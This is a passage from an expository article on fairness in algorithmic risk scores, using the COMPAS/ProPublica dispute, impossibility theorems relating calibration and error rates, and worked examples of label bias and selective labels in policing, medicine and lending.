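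Finally, they found it odd that ProPublica's regression used later arrests to explain an earlier score. The order is unusual, but its purpose is to compare people with the same outcome. Their more basic point was that a higher average score for one group is not evidence of bias if that group also has more arrests. That is a standard principle in educational and psychological testing, and it is correct as long as arrests are a sound measure of what the test is supposed to predict.

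### A mistake in the two-year sample

The two-year sample used for the error rates and both replies contained an error that went unreported until 2019, when Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, plotted the dates when defendants took the COMPAS questionnaire. ProPublica's arrest records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014, could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed those people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. As a result, the sample included 998 recidivists who should have been excluded.

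Removing them lowers the overall two-year rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It changes some of the disputed figures a lot and others hardly at all:

| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

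The false positive rate can't change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of them. The false negative rate could have changed, but the 998 extra recidivists had a similar mix of scores to the others. COMPAS had flagged 62 percent of them and 63 percent of the recidivists who belonged in the sample.

ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction, but Northpointe's claim of predictive parity is weaker. Among flagged people, the gap in rearrest rates between the races grows from 4 points to 6, and about half of the white defendants flagged by COMPAS had no new arrest within two years. Barenstein points out that Northpointe and Flores and colleagues also missed the mistake and so overstated recidivism. The arrest rates that Flores and colleagues gave for each band are too high, although there is no reason in the correction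 to think that their comparison between the races would reverse.

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues write that computer scientists routinely use ProPublica's data to demonstrate new fairness methods, often without considering the complexities of criminal justice. Barenstein found that researchers had generally used the data as ProPublica provided it.

### Age, race and a secret formula

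ProPublica's regression held up less well than its error rates. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to infer part of the COMPAS formula without access to the formula itself. They reasoned that the lowest possible raw score at any age should belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one. If age enters the formula as a simple weighted term, as Northpointe's guide indicates, a plot of those lowest scores against age should be a straight line, but the line was bent. By their estimate, being ten years older lowers the raw score by about 0.56 points for a person in their twenties but only by about 0.21 points for a person past fifty.

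Age affects the score more than almost anything else, and in this data it is correlated with race. If a regression gets the effect of age wrong, the race coefficient can include part of that error. Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as assuming a linear effect of age. The published table instead uses three age groups, but these are also crude, since a man of 26 and a man of 44 fall in the same group.

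Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the raw scores and tried to predict what was left from criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race. Adding race hardly helped, lowering the typical error of their best model from 0.520 points to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. This is a hypothesis about a formula they could not see. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drugs, and even their best models left much of the score unexplained.

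Researchers still disagree about this. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies three statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of race and finds that Black people's scores are 12 to 19 percent higher when criminal history, socioeconomic status and location are held equal. Such methods can handle age more flexibly than ProPublica did, but they still depend on having the right background facts about each defendant, and Northpointe's full questionnaire data is not public. The safest conclusion is that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants with similar recorded histories, that the size of the gap depends on the method, and that nobody outside the company can say exactly which inputs are responsible.

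Rudin and colleagues also challenged ProPublica's interpretation of the error rates, though not the arithmetic. They showed that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, so unequal error rates are not evidence that a formula contains race or a disguised version of it. Unequal rates can still matter to the people affected, because a false alarm harms them whichever input caused it.

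Rudin and colleagues argue that the main problem with COMPAS is its secrecy. They describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He later found the error but could not show that it had changed his score, because he could not see how the score was calculated. They also found people in the Broward data who had serious criminal records but the lowest possible score, which may reflect data entry errors or factors that outsiders cannot check. They argue that courts gain nothing from a secret model, because simple public models based on age and past crimes predict about as well.

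Two Northpointe researchers, Jackson and Mendoza, answered that the guide gives only an informal description for practitioners, and that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) pointed out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the "informal description" is an equation and that the agency's access does not help the defendant. They added that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's work only because it had published its data and code. Barenstein's discovery was also possible only because of that publication.

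### What everyone counted as reoffending

ProPublica's false positives and Northpointe's predictive parity both depend on the same arrest data, and both sides treated new arrests as an accurate record of who had reoffended. Angwin and colleagues called Black defendants without a new arrest "wrongly" labeled as future criminals, as if the absence of an arrest proved that they had committed no crime. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that policing patterns might bias the justice system against poor minorities. Yet when they found more new arrests among Black defendants, they attributed the gap in scores to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism."

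## Why a calibrated score has unequal error rates

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because one equation relates a score's error rates, the reliability of its flags and the base rate. If a flag is equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, at least one of the error rates has to differ between them.

### One equation from the two-by-two table

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the equation as

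FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. To see where it comes from, go back to the invented table of 1,000 people, 200 of whom had the outcome, and count the false alarms:

1. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of the people with the outcome. That is 90 percent of 200, or 180 true alarms.
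2. Each true alarm comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The PPV is 60 percent, so the ratio is 40 to 60, and 180 true alarms come with 120 false ones.
3. Dividing the 120 false alarms by the 800 people without the outcome gives a false positive rate of 15 percent.

The factor p/(1 − p) is the 200 from the first step divided by the 800 from the last. The result follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any such table, however good or bad the score.

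With the Broward base rates of 51 and 39 percent, ProPublica's counts give these factors:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product: false positive rate | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

Multiplying the three factors gives the published false positive rates of 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. The last column shows how much each factor contributes to the gap. If the other two factors had been equal, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, which widened the gap. Its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which narrowed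 the gap a little.

To close the gap, a court could lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23 percent while holding their PPV at the white figure of 59 percent. The score would then have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, instead of 28 percent. Alternatively, the court could give Black defendants both of the white error rates. Their PPV would then have to be 70 percent, against 59 percent for white defendants, so flagged Black defendants would be more likely to have a new arrest than flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks that giving up equal PPVs may be the best choice in some cases, either with a different score or with a separate threshold for each group. Choosing another common threshold would not equalize the error rates, since she found them unequal across the range of COMPAS cutoffs.

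### The theorem for scores

This equation is about flags, so the trouble might seem to come from squeezing ten scores into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, show that it is there in the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** the strict version, in which the rate of the outcome must equal the score.
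- **Balance for the negative class:** people *without* the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people *with* the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores without a threshold. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

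The proof starts from the fact that the calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. If 100 people have a score of 30 percent, their scores add up to 30, and calibration means that 30 of them have the outcome. The same is true at every other score, so it is true for the group as a whole.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and people with the outcome have an average score of 60 percent in both. Calibration requires the first group's scores to add up to 50. The 50 people with the outcome account for 30, which leaves 20 for the other 50 people, an average of 40 percent. The second group's scores must add up to 20. The 20 people with the outcome account for 12, which leaves 8 for the other 80 people, an average of 10 percent. Equal averages for people with the outcome (balance for the positive class) therefore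 rule out equal averages for people without it (balance for the negative class) here.

To show that no other number would have worked, let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The sum of the scores, divided by the size of the group, gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

With a base rate of 50 percent, x must equal 1 − y. With a base rate of 20 percent, x must equal a quarter of 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, which means that prediction is perfect, with a score of 100 percent for everyone who has the outcome and zero for everyone else.

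If the base rates are equal, the same equation applies to both groups, and a score can meet all three conditions. Giving everyone the base rate as a score does this, for example. Equal base rates don't guarantee balance, though, because a score may still be more informative about one group than the other.

The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as software scores, whether or not they use race. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions must either be nearly perfect or apply to groups with nearly equal base rates. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

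### What a developer can keep alongside calibration

A calibrated score can satisfy the equation for x and y and still meet one of the two balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a score can equalize one kind of error across groups, or one weighted combination of both kinds, but cannot equalize two separate measures unless it is perfect. The paper also shows that if the developer cannot improve the scores of the group with more errors, the only way to equalize the chosen measure is to make the other group's scores worse.

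The method is to pick some members of the better-served group at random and replace their scores with the group's average. Suppose one group has a base rate of 50 percent, with an average score of 15 percent for people without the outcome and 85 percent for people with it. A second group has a base rate of 20 percent, and its averages are 10 and 60 percent. To raise the second group's average for people without the outcome from 10 to 15 percent, the developer gives a random half of the group a score of 20 percent, regardless of their records. The scores are still calibrated, and people without the outcome now average 15 percent in both groups. But the second group's average for people with the outcome has dropped from 60 to 40 percent, which widens the gap between the groups for those people from 25 points to 45.

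Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method can equalize an error rate between two groups and keep the scores calibrated with fewer errors than randomizing some of the scores. They find this result hard to accept because two people with identical records can randomly get different scores. In census data, equalizing false negative rates between men and women in a prediction of high income widened the gap in false positive rates. A heart disease data set of 906 adults needed little adjustment. The researchers counted a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive, and the weighted errors for middle-aged and older patients were already almost equal.

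The COMPAS scores could not be adjusted to equalize even one error rate while staying calibrated. In a rough calculation from ProPublica's counts, each defendant's score is the rate of new arrests among people of the same race with the same flag. Among defendants without a new arrest, the average score is then 48 percent for Black defendants and 36 percent for white defendants. Withholding all information about white defendants would raise their average only to their base rate of 39 percent. Pleiss and colleagues could match both error rates on this data only by giving up calibration.

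### An exact account of partial violations

Real scores usually fall somewhat short on all three conditions, and the theorem does not say how the shortfalls are related. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the exact relation for yes-or-no outcomes. The score has to be calibrated overall, though not within each group. Then

C + B = MSE × (s₁ − s₀).

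C measures miscalibration. It is a weighted sum, over all scores, of the first group's outcome rate minus the second group's. B measures imbalance. It is a weighted sum of the first group's average score minus the second group's, calculated once among people with the outcome and once among people without it. Each weight is the share of all people who have that score (for C) or that outcome (for B), times the first group's share of those people, times the second group's share. A score that only one group receives therefore has a weight of zero.

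On the right, MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between score and outcome. The first group makes up a share s₁ of the people with the outcome and a share s₀ of the people without it.

The identity also works for a simple flag if everyone flagged gets the overall rate of the outcome among flagged people as a score, and likewise for everyone else. In Broward County those two scores are 62 and 32 percent. The left-hand side, worked out from ProPublica's counts, looks like this:

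| Black defendants compared with white defendants | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests among flagged people | 3.8 points | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| New arrests among people not flagged | 6.1 points | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Average score of people with a new arrest | 5.9 points | 0.104 | 0.0062 |
| Average score of people without one | 6.4 points | 0.132 | 0.0085 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

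On the right-hand side, the mean squared error is 0.226. Black defendants make up 66.3 percent of the people with a new arrest and 54.7 percent of those without, a difference of about 0.116. Multiplying the mean squared error by this difference gives 0.0263 again.

Elzayn and Goldin call this total the "unfairness budget," a slightly misleading name. The first two rows are the gaps that Northpointe could point to, where Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants with the same flag. The last two are ProPublica's, where Black defendants had higher scores than white defendants with the same outcome. The first pair suggests that the score was too lenient on Black defendants and the second that it was too harsh, but all four gaps have the same sign, so they add up. Gaps with opposite signs would cancel, so a total of zero would not prove that every gap was zero. Elzayn and Goldin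 say that this canceling is arithmetic, not a claim that one wrong makes up for another.

The identity shows how much closing Northpointe's gaps in reliability would have widened ProPublica's gaps in error rates. Miscalibration accounts for 0.0116 of the Broward total and imbalance for 0.0147. If the flag had been equally reliable for both races, with the same mean squared error, the imbalance would have had to rise to the full 0.0263, about 1.8 times its actual size.

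The identity also shows that a developer can reduce the total only by reducing the mean squared error, because the difference s₁ − s₀ depends on the people and the label. Halving the error halves the total. Giving every COMPAS defendant the overall rate of 47 percent produces an error of 0.249, and the flag reduces that by only about a tenth. Even when the total falls, one kind of gap can grow. For example, the flag is more accurate than giving everyone 47 percent, but it introduces an imbalance that the uniform score doesn't have.

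Elzayn and Goldin tested this identity on four data sets: the COMPAS data, census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. They trained four types of model on each, starting with one feature and adding more, then corrected the overall calibration and sorted the scores into 20 bins of equal size. The totals stayed close to the predicted values on all four data sets and fell fairly steadily as the models gained features. Because the identity is a theorem, the results mainly confirm that estimates from ordinary samples are accurate enough to use.

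Their second experiment is more informative for developers. They applied nine fairness methods from two software libraries, and also penalized models directly for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another and to reduce accuracy, which raised the total violation. On the COMPAS data, penalizing the gap among people *with* a new arrest raised the gap among people *without* one until it changed sign.

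These impossibility results do not automatically carry over to outcomes that can take many values, such as medical spending. Suppose patients' spending is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and a score predicts $7,500 for everyone in the upper half and $2,500 for everyone in the lower half. Let 90 percent of the upper half and 10 percent of the lower half belong to one group, with no other difference between the groups. Both groups then spend the same on average at each score, and everyone at a given level of spending has the same score, even though the groups' average spending differs and the score is far from perfect. This example, adapted from Elzayn and Goldin, depends on a sudden jump in the predictions, because patients who spend $4,999 and $5,001 get predictions $5,000 apart. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if the predictions for any two patients never differ by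 more than their actual outcomes do, and one group's share of patients rises or falls steadily with spending.

### Whether unequal error rates show bias

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that comparing error rates is a poor way to measure fairness. In their view, fairness depends on whether a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard, which should be judged at the margin, among people whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

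In the following example, each group has 100 people, every score is exactly right, and the threshold is 50 percent for everybody:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (flagged) | 50 | 20 |
| People with a 20% risk (not flagged) | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged people without the outcome | 20 | 8 |
| All people without the outcome | 60 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

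Everyone with a 60 percent risk is flagged, in either group, and 60 percent of the flagged people in each group have the outcome. But group A's false positive rate is three times as high as group B's, because a larger share of its members are in the riskier category. To equalize the rates, the decision-maker would have to leave some people in group A unflagged while flagging people in group B with the same risk, or flag people in group B with a 20 percent risk.

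Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated what equalizing false positive rates would involve in Broward County, where 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. They assumed society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a risk threshold of 25 percent for everyone. The best way to equalize the rates under that assumption was to detain white defendants above a risk of 17 percent and Black defendants above 31 percent. (Their 2018 text prints these two numbers in reverse, but its argument only works in this order.) White defendants would then face too strict a standard. If the victims of violent crime mostly come from the offender's own community, the overly lenient standard for Black defendants would harm Black neighborhoods.

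They also warn against reading a high false positive rate as a sign of poor information. Their predictions of violent arrests ranked Black defendants about as well as white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. Blurring the scores of Black defendants equalized the false positive rates but lowered that group's AUC to 0.57, barely better than chance.

A group's false positive rate can improve when its situation gets worse. Suppose police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offenses. This brings 120 more people into court, all of whom get low scores and none of whom later has the outcome. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20 in 60 to 20 in 180, or 11 percent, the same as group B's. The court still flags the same 20 people by mistake, and 120 others now have an arrest record.

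These are strong reasons not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of a double standard, but they don't show that the gap is harmless. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged people a heavier penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between groups in average penalty equals the gap in false positive rates times the extra penalty for being flagged. If a court jailed every flagged defendant for 12 months and released the rest, Broward's rates would mean that defendants with no new arrest spent an average of 5.4 months in jail if they were Black and 2.8 months if they were white.

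She also checked whether defendants' records explain the gap. Among people without a new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of priors and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Black defendants with no new arrest were therefore more likely to be flagged than white defendants with similar basic records. This does not fully answer Corbett-Davies and Goel, because people who match on those four facts can still differ in risk.

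The distribution of risk also depends on what the developer measures. Suppose that in the example above, a new question splits the people with a 60 percent risk into equal halves with risks of 90 and 30 percent. The court now flags only the half with a 90 percent risk, and the false positive rates drop to about 4 percent in group A and 1.4 percent in group B. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 3, although group A's rate is still three times as high. More people with the outcome now go unflagged, but the gap in false negative rates also narrows, from 32 points to 24. Pleiss and colleagues likewise suggest collecting more data or better features for the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that better information will rarely remove the gap, but a developer who could get it cheaply has less excuse for the gap that remains.

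### The label in the equations

Treating equally risky people alike makes sense only if the risk concerns the right outcome, and we cannot check that with any of this mathematics. Kleinberg and colleagues assume nothing about where the labels come from. Chouldechova's equation holds both for ProPublica's faulty sample and for Barenstein's corrected version, in which the lower base rates and lower PPVs offset each other.

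The equation would hold even if arrests gave a distorted picture of crime. Suppose that 40 percent of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and that police arrest 75 percent of the offenders in one group and 50 percent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 percent, so by the theorem, a score that is calibrated to arrests in both groups must violate at least one of the balance conditions unless it predicts arrests perfectly. No one could tell from the table of arrests that the two groups had offended at the same rate.

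## How a score can be calibrated to the wrong outcome

A calibration test compares scores with labels, so it cannot detect a fault in the labels themselves. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer fits the score to a label, such as a new arrest, so the score estimates the chance of the label.
2. The label tracks the target differently in different groups. Police may, for example, arrest a larger share of offenders in one neighborhood than in another.
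3. Whoever tests the score for calibration compares it with the same label.
4. The score can therefore pass the test in every group and still misstate the chance of the target, by a different amount in each group.

Steps 1 and 3 describe ordinary practice, and step 4 follows from the other three, so the argument depends on step 2, which describes label bias. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn this into a formal criterion. Let s be the best possible prediction of the label Y from a person's features X and group G, and let T be the target. The label is biased if, for two groups a and b,

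E[T | s, G = a] ≠ E[T | s, G = b], where s = E[Y | X, G].

People with the same prediction s have the target outcome at different rates in the two groups. Because s is already the best possible prediction, neither a better algorithm nor more data of the same kind would remove the problem.

### The size of the error

Take everyone in a group with the same score r. Let q be the share of them who commit an offense, and d the share of those offenders whom police arrest. If police never arrest anyone who has not offended, the share with an arrest is q × d. A score that is calibrated to arrests equals that share, so r = qd, and the true rate of offending is

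q = r/d.

If police arrest half of the offenders, people who score 20 percent offend at a rate of 40 percent. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G’Sell and Chouldechova (2020) use the same relation and call the offenders whom police miss "hidden recidivists."

d is the arrest rate among offenders with a given score, so it may vary within a group. Someone who commits three offenses, each with a 40 percent chance of arrest, has a 78 percent chance of being arrested at least once. If the chance is 80 percent each time, that figure is 99 percent. If people with high scores offend more often, d will be higher for them, and the difference in d between a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one will be smaller at the top of the scale.

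Police do sometimes arrest innocent people. Let f be the share of people who commit no offense but whom police arrest anyway. Then r = qd + (1 − q)f, which gives

q = (r − f)/(d − f),

as long as offenders are more likely than others to be arrested (d is greater than f). Suppose the score is 16 percent and police arrest 80 percent of offenders. With no false arrests, the offending rate is 20 percent. If police also arrest 2 percent of the people who do not offend, it is about 18 percent. At 3.8 percent the two kinds of error cancel out and the score is correct by accident. Above that, the score overstates offending. Fogliato and colleagues leave false arrests out of their main analysis to keep it simple, and they say that this is implausible in practice.

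### Two districts

In this invented example, two districts, Ashby and Brook, each have 1,000 people and the same number of offenders. Police arrest 80 percent of offenders in Ashby and 40 percent in Brook, and arrest nobody else.

| | Ashby, lower risk | Ashby, higher risk | Brook, lower risk | Brook, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Share who offend | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
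| Share arrested, and so the score | 16% | 32% | 8% | 16% |
| People who do not offend | 400 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Flagged at a 15% threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The score is perfectly calibrated to arrests in both districts. In each district, police arrest 80 of the 500 people with a score of 16 percent. But 100 of the 500 in Ashby commit an offense, compared with 200 of the 500 in Brook.

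A court that flags everyone above 15 percent flags all 700 people in Ashby who do not offend, and 300 of the 700 in Brook. That threshold corresponds to a risk of offending of about 19 percent in Ashby (0.15/0.8) and 37.5 percent in Brook (0.15/0.4). The court therefore holds the two districts to different standards, although it appears to apply a single standard, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend.

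The other checks on the arrest data would also mislead the court. Among the people it flags, 24 percent in Ashby and 16 percent in Brook are arrested again, which suggests that the court is too lenient on Ashby. But 30 percent of those flagged in Ashby and 40 percent in Brook offend, which suggests the opposite. In each district, 30 percent of all people offend, but 24 percent are arrested in Ashby and 12 percent in Brook, so a difference in base rates would seem to explain why Ashby has more false positives.

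### Illness that nobody recorded

The same formula works for illness if d is the share of sick people whom doctors diagnose. Suppose that Ashby and Brook are two groups of patients, with the same numbers as before, and that a clinic offers extra care to everyone with a score above 15 percent. All of the Ashby patients get the offer, but the 500 Brook patients with a score of 8 percent do not, although 100 of them are ill. A third of Brook's 300 sick patients therefore miss out. The group with less complete records is worse off when a high score brings help, but better off when it brings a burden.

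Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show this with data from a diabetes survey. They trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, using age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Then they compared its scores with a fuller label that also counted people whose blood test showed diabetes. The scores were too low for every group, and the shortfall was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers think unequal access to doctors is part of the reason, citing evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients in similar health.

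Screening is worthwhile at a risk of only 1.5 percent. If doctors had diagnosed 75 percent of cases in one group and 50 percent in another, patients at a threshold of 1.5 percent on the diagnosis score would have a true risk of 2 percent in the first group and 3 percent in the second.

Hospital data often have the same fault because of how developers treat missing tests. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers of many models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, count untested patients as healthy. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the few patients whom doctors test. But a patient then has a positive label only if she is ill and a doctor ordered the test. If doctors test one group less, the model will tend to understate that group's risk. Doctors who follow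 the model will go on testing the group too little, and the next round of data will contain the same gap.

Unequal testing rates alone do not cause this harm, because a healthier group needs fewer tests. Chang and colleagues reserve the word "undertesting" for cases where one group gets fewer tests at the same level of risk. Undertesting does little damage to the labels if the untested patients are all healthy. It also creates no gap in the model's performance if the two groups have the same features and the same risks and the model is not given group membership, because the model then understates risk equally for both groups. Chang and colleagues think such similar groups are unlikely in practice.

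### Errors that are the same in every group

If police arrested 40 percent of offenders in both districts, the scores would be 8 and 16 percent in both. They would be too low by a factor of 2.5, but a score of 16 percent would correspond to the same rate of offending in Ashby as in Brook, and the order of the scores would be right. A program that gives its places to the top 3 percent would choose the same people as before. A court with a fixed threshold would flag too few people, to the same degree in each district, and it could lower the threshold if it learned how many offenders police miss.

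Researchers have proved versions of this result. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that when labels are wrong at the same rates in every group, equalizing both error rates on the recorded labels also equalizes them on the true labels. Their proof assumes that a prediction is related to the truth only through the recorded label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that if a label differs from the target only by independent random noise, adding information to a model generally still improves its predictions of the target.

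Label errors that affect all groups equally can still make risk scores too high or too low. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes uniform error, where every label is equally likely to be wrong, from error that depends on the true outcome. Missed arrests are the second kind, since only offenders can escape arrest, and a model trained on such labels gives biased estimates. A clinic that screens people at 1.5 percent risk needs accurate scores as well as a correct ranking.

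### Why leaving out race does not solve it

Removing race from the features does not change the labels, and the other features often come from the same records as the labels. Suppose every higher-risk person in the two districts has committed ten past offenses and every lower-risk person five, and police made arrests for 80 percent of those offenses in Ashby and 40 percent in Brook. Higher-risk people then have eight past arrests in Ashby and four in Brook, while lower-risk people have four in Ashby and two in Brook.

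Now a developer builds a score from past arrests alone. People with eight past arrests get 32 percent, people with four get 16 percent and people with two get 8 percent, the same scores as in the table. Lower-risk people in Ashby and higher-risk people in Brook have identical records, so they get identical scores. The score is calibrated in both districts without using race or address.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain that people with identical arrest records can have behaved differently, because fewer offenses lead to the same number of arrests where policing is heavy. They simulated behavior and arrests in neighborhoods with different levels of policing, then trained one model on past arrests and another on past arrests plus neighborhood. The model with neighborhood predicted future arrests better. But when neighborhood had little effect on behavior, that model predicted behavior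 worse, because it raised the scores of people in heavily policed areas, who had probably offended less than people elsewhere with the same number of arrests. Leaving out a feature can therefore improve predictions of behavior.

Features that measured offending directly, unaffected by policing, would help the developer in the two districts. A model that used them and left out the district would score all lower-risk people at 12 percent and all higher-risk people at 24 percent in both places. A 15 percent threshold would then flag 300 of the 700 people in each district who do not offend. But an auditor who checked this score against arrests would reject it, because police arrest 16 percent of the people who score 12 percent in Ashby and 8 percent of those in Brook. Fitting a separate model for each district would restore calibration to arrests, but it would also bring back the original scores.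 Mhasawade and colleagues warn that when a label is biased, steps that improve calibration to it, such as fitting separate models by group, can create unfairness with respect to the target.

For this reason, Corbett-Davies and Goel treat errors in features and errors in labels differently. If past drug arrests overstate how often Black defendants offend but the label is accurate, a model that includes race can learn to give those arrests less weight. If the label is inaccurate, the model has no accurate outcome to learn from. They call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

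### Why equalizing error rates on the same label does not solve it

An agency might instead choose thresholds that make error rates match across groups. If it calculates those rates from the biased label, the true error rates may still differ. Wang and colleagues give an invented example in which one group's labels are accurate and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. A rule that catches half of the recorded positives in each group catches half of the true positives in the first group and two-thirds in the second.

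They also tried this with census data on income. They flipped 30 percent of the women's labels at random, then trained one model normally and another to have equal true positive rates for men and women. Requiring equal rates reduced accuracy for men from 80 to 73 percent, even though they hadn't changed the men's labels.

In some cases, though, equalizing true positive rates on biased labels can recover the best rule for the true ones, as Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the groups have equal base rates and that positive cases in the disadvantaged group go unrecorded at random. The two districts meet both conditions. If the court flags the higher-risk half of each district, it misses a third of the people with arrests (80 of 240 and 40 of 120) and a third of the offenders in each district. The share missed is the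 same for people with arrests and for offenders because police catch a random sample of the offenders in each district.

The result depends heavily on that randomness. Suppose that people in Brook with high scores get closer supervision, so police arrest 60 percent of the offenders among them but only 10 percent of the other offenders. Only 10 of Brook's 130 arrests are then of people the court did not flag, so the false negative rate appears to be 8 percent when it is actually 33 percent. In Ashby it still appears to be 33 percent. The true rates are equal, but if the court tried to equalize the apparent rates, it would have to flag more people in Ashby, fewer in Brook, or both.

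Equalizing false positive rates is unreliable even when police miss offenders at random. People without an arrest include offenders who were never caught, 180 in Brook and 60 in Ashby. If the higher-risk half of each district is flagged, the false positive rate is 43 percent in both when measured by offenses, but 45 percent in Ashby and 48 percent in Brook when measured by arrests.

### Selective labels

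In the examples so far, everybody had a label, even if it was sometimes wrong. Defendants held in jail and applicants refused a loan have none. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can arise even when the label is exactly right. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that lenders care directly about whether borrowers fail to pay, but can observe this only among people who got loans.

Suppose two groups of 100 defendants have identical files. In each group, 50 have a 20 percent risk of offending and 50 have a 40 percent risk, but judges can see which is which only in the courtroom. They release everyone in group A and only the 50 lower-risk defendants in group B. Among those released, 30 of 100 offend in group A and 10 of 50 in group B. Scores of 30 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B are therefore calibrated among released defendants. If a court applies these scores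 to all new defendants with the same files, the score for group B will be 10 percentage points too low.

The problem in this example arises because the judges saw something that the data did not include. If they had decided entirely from features in the data, released and detained people with the same features would have had the same risk, and the rates among those released would have applied to those detained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this kind of censoring as pervasive beyond criminal justice, especially where someone screens people in or out.

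Although the harsh judges made group B look safer in that example, selective labels can also harm a group that decision-makers treated harshly in the past. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show how this can happen when a lender tries to equalize its treatment of creditworthy applicants. Suppose each group has 100 creditworthy applicants, and the lender previously approved all 100 in one group but only the 50 with the highest scores in the other. It now sets thresholds that would approve half of the creditworthy people in its records for each group, which comes to 50 people in the favored group and 25 in the other. The rule looks equal in the lender's data, but creditworthy applicants in the favored group are twice as likely to be approved.

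Even a randomized experiment leaves part of the problem unsolved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports on a trial in a Wisconsin county that tested how a pretrial score affects judges' decisions. When a judge required cash bail, the researchers could not see what the defendant would have done if released without bail. As D’Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that people hope to improve.

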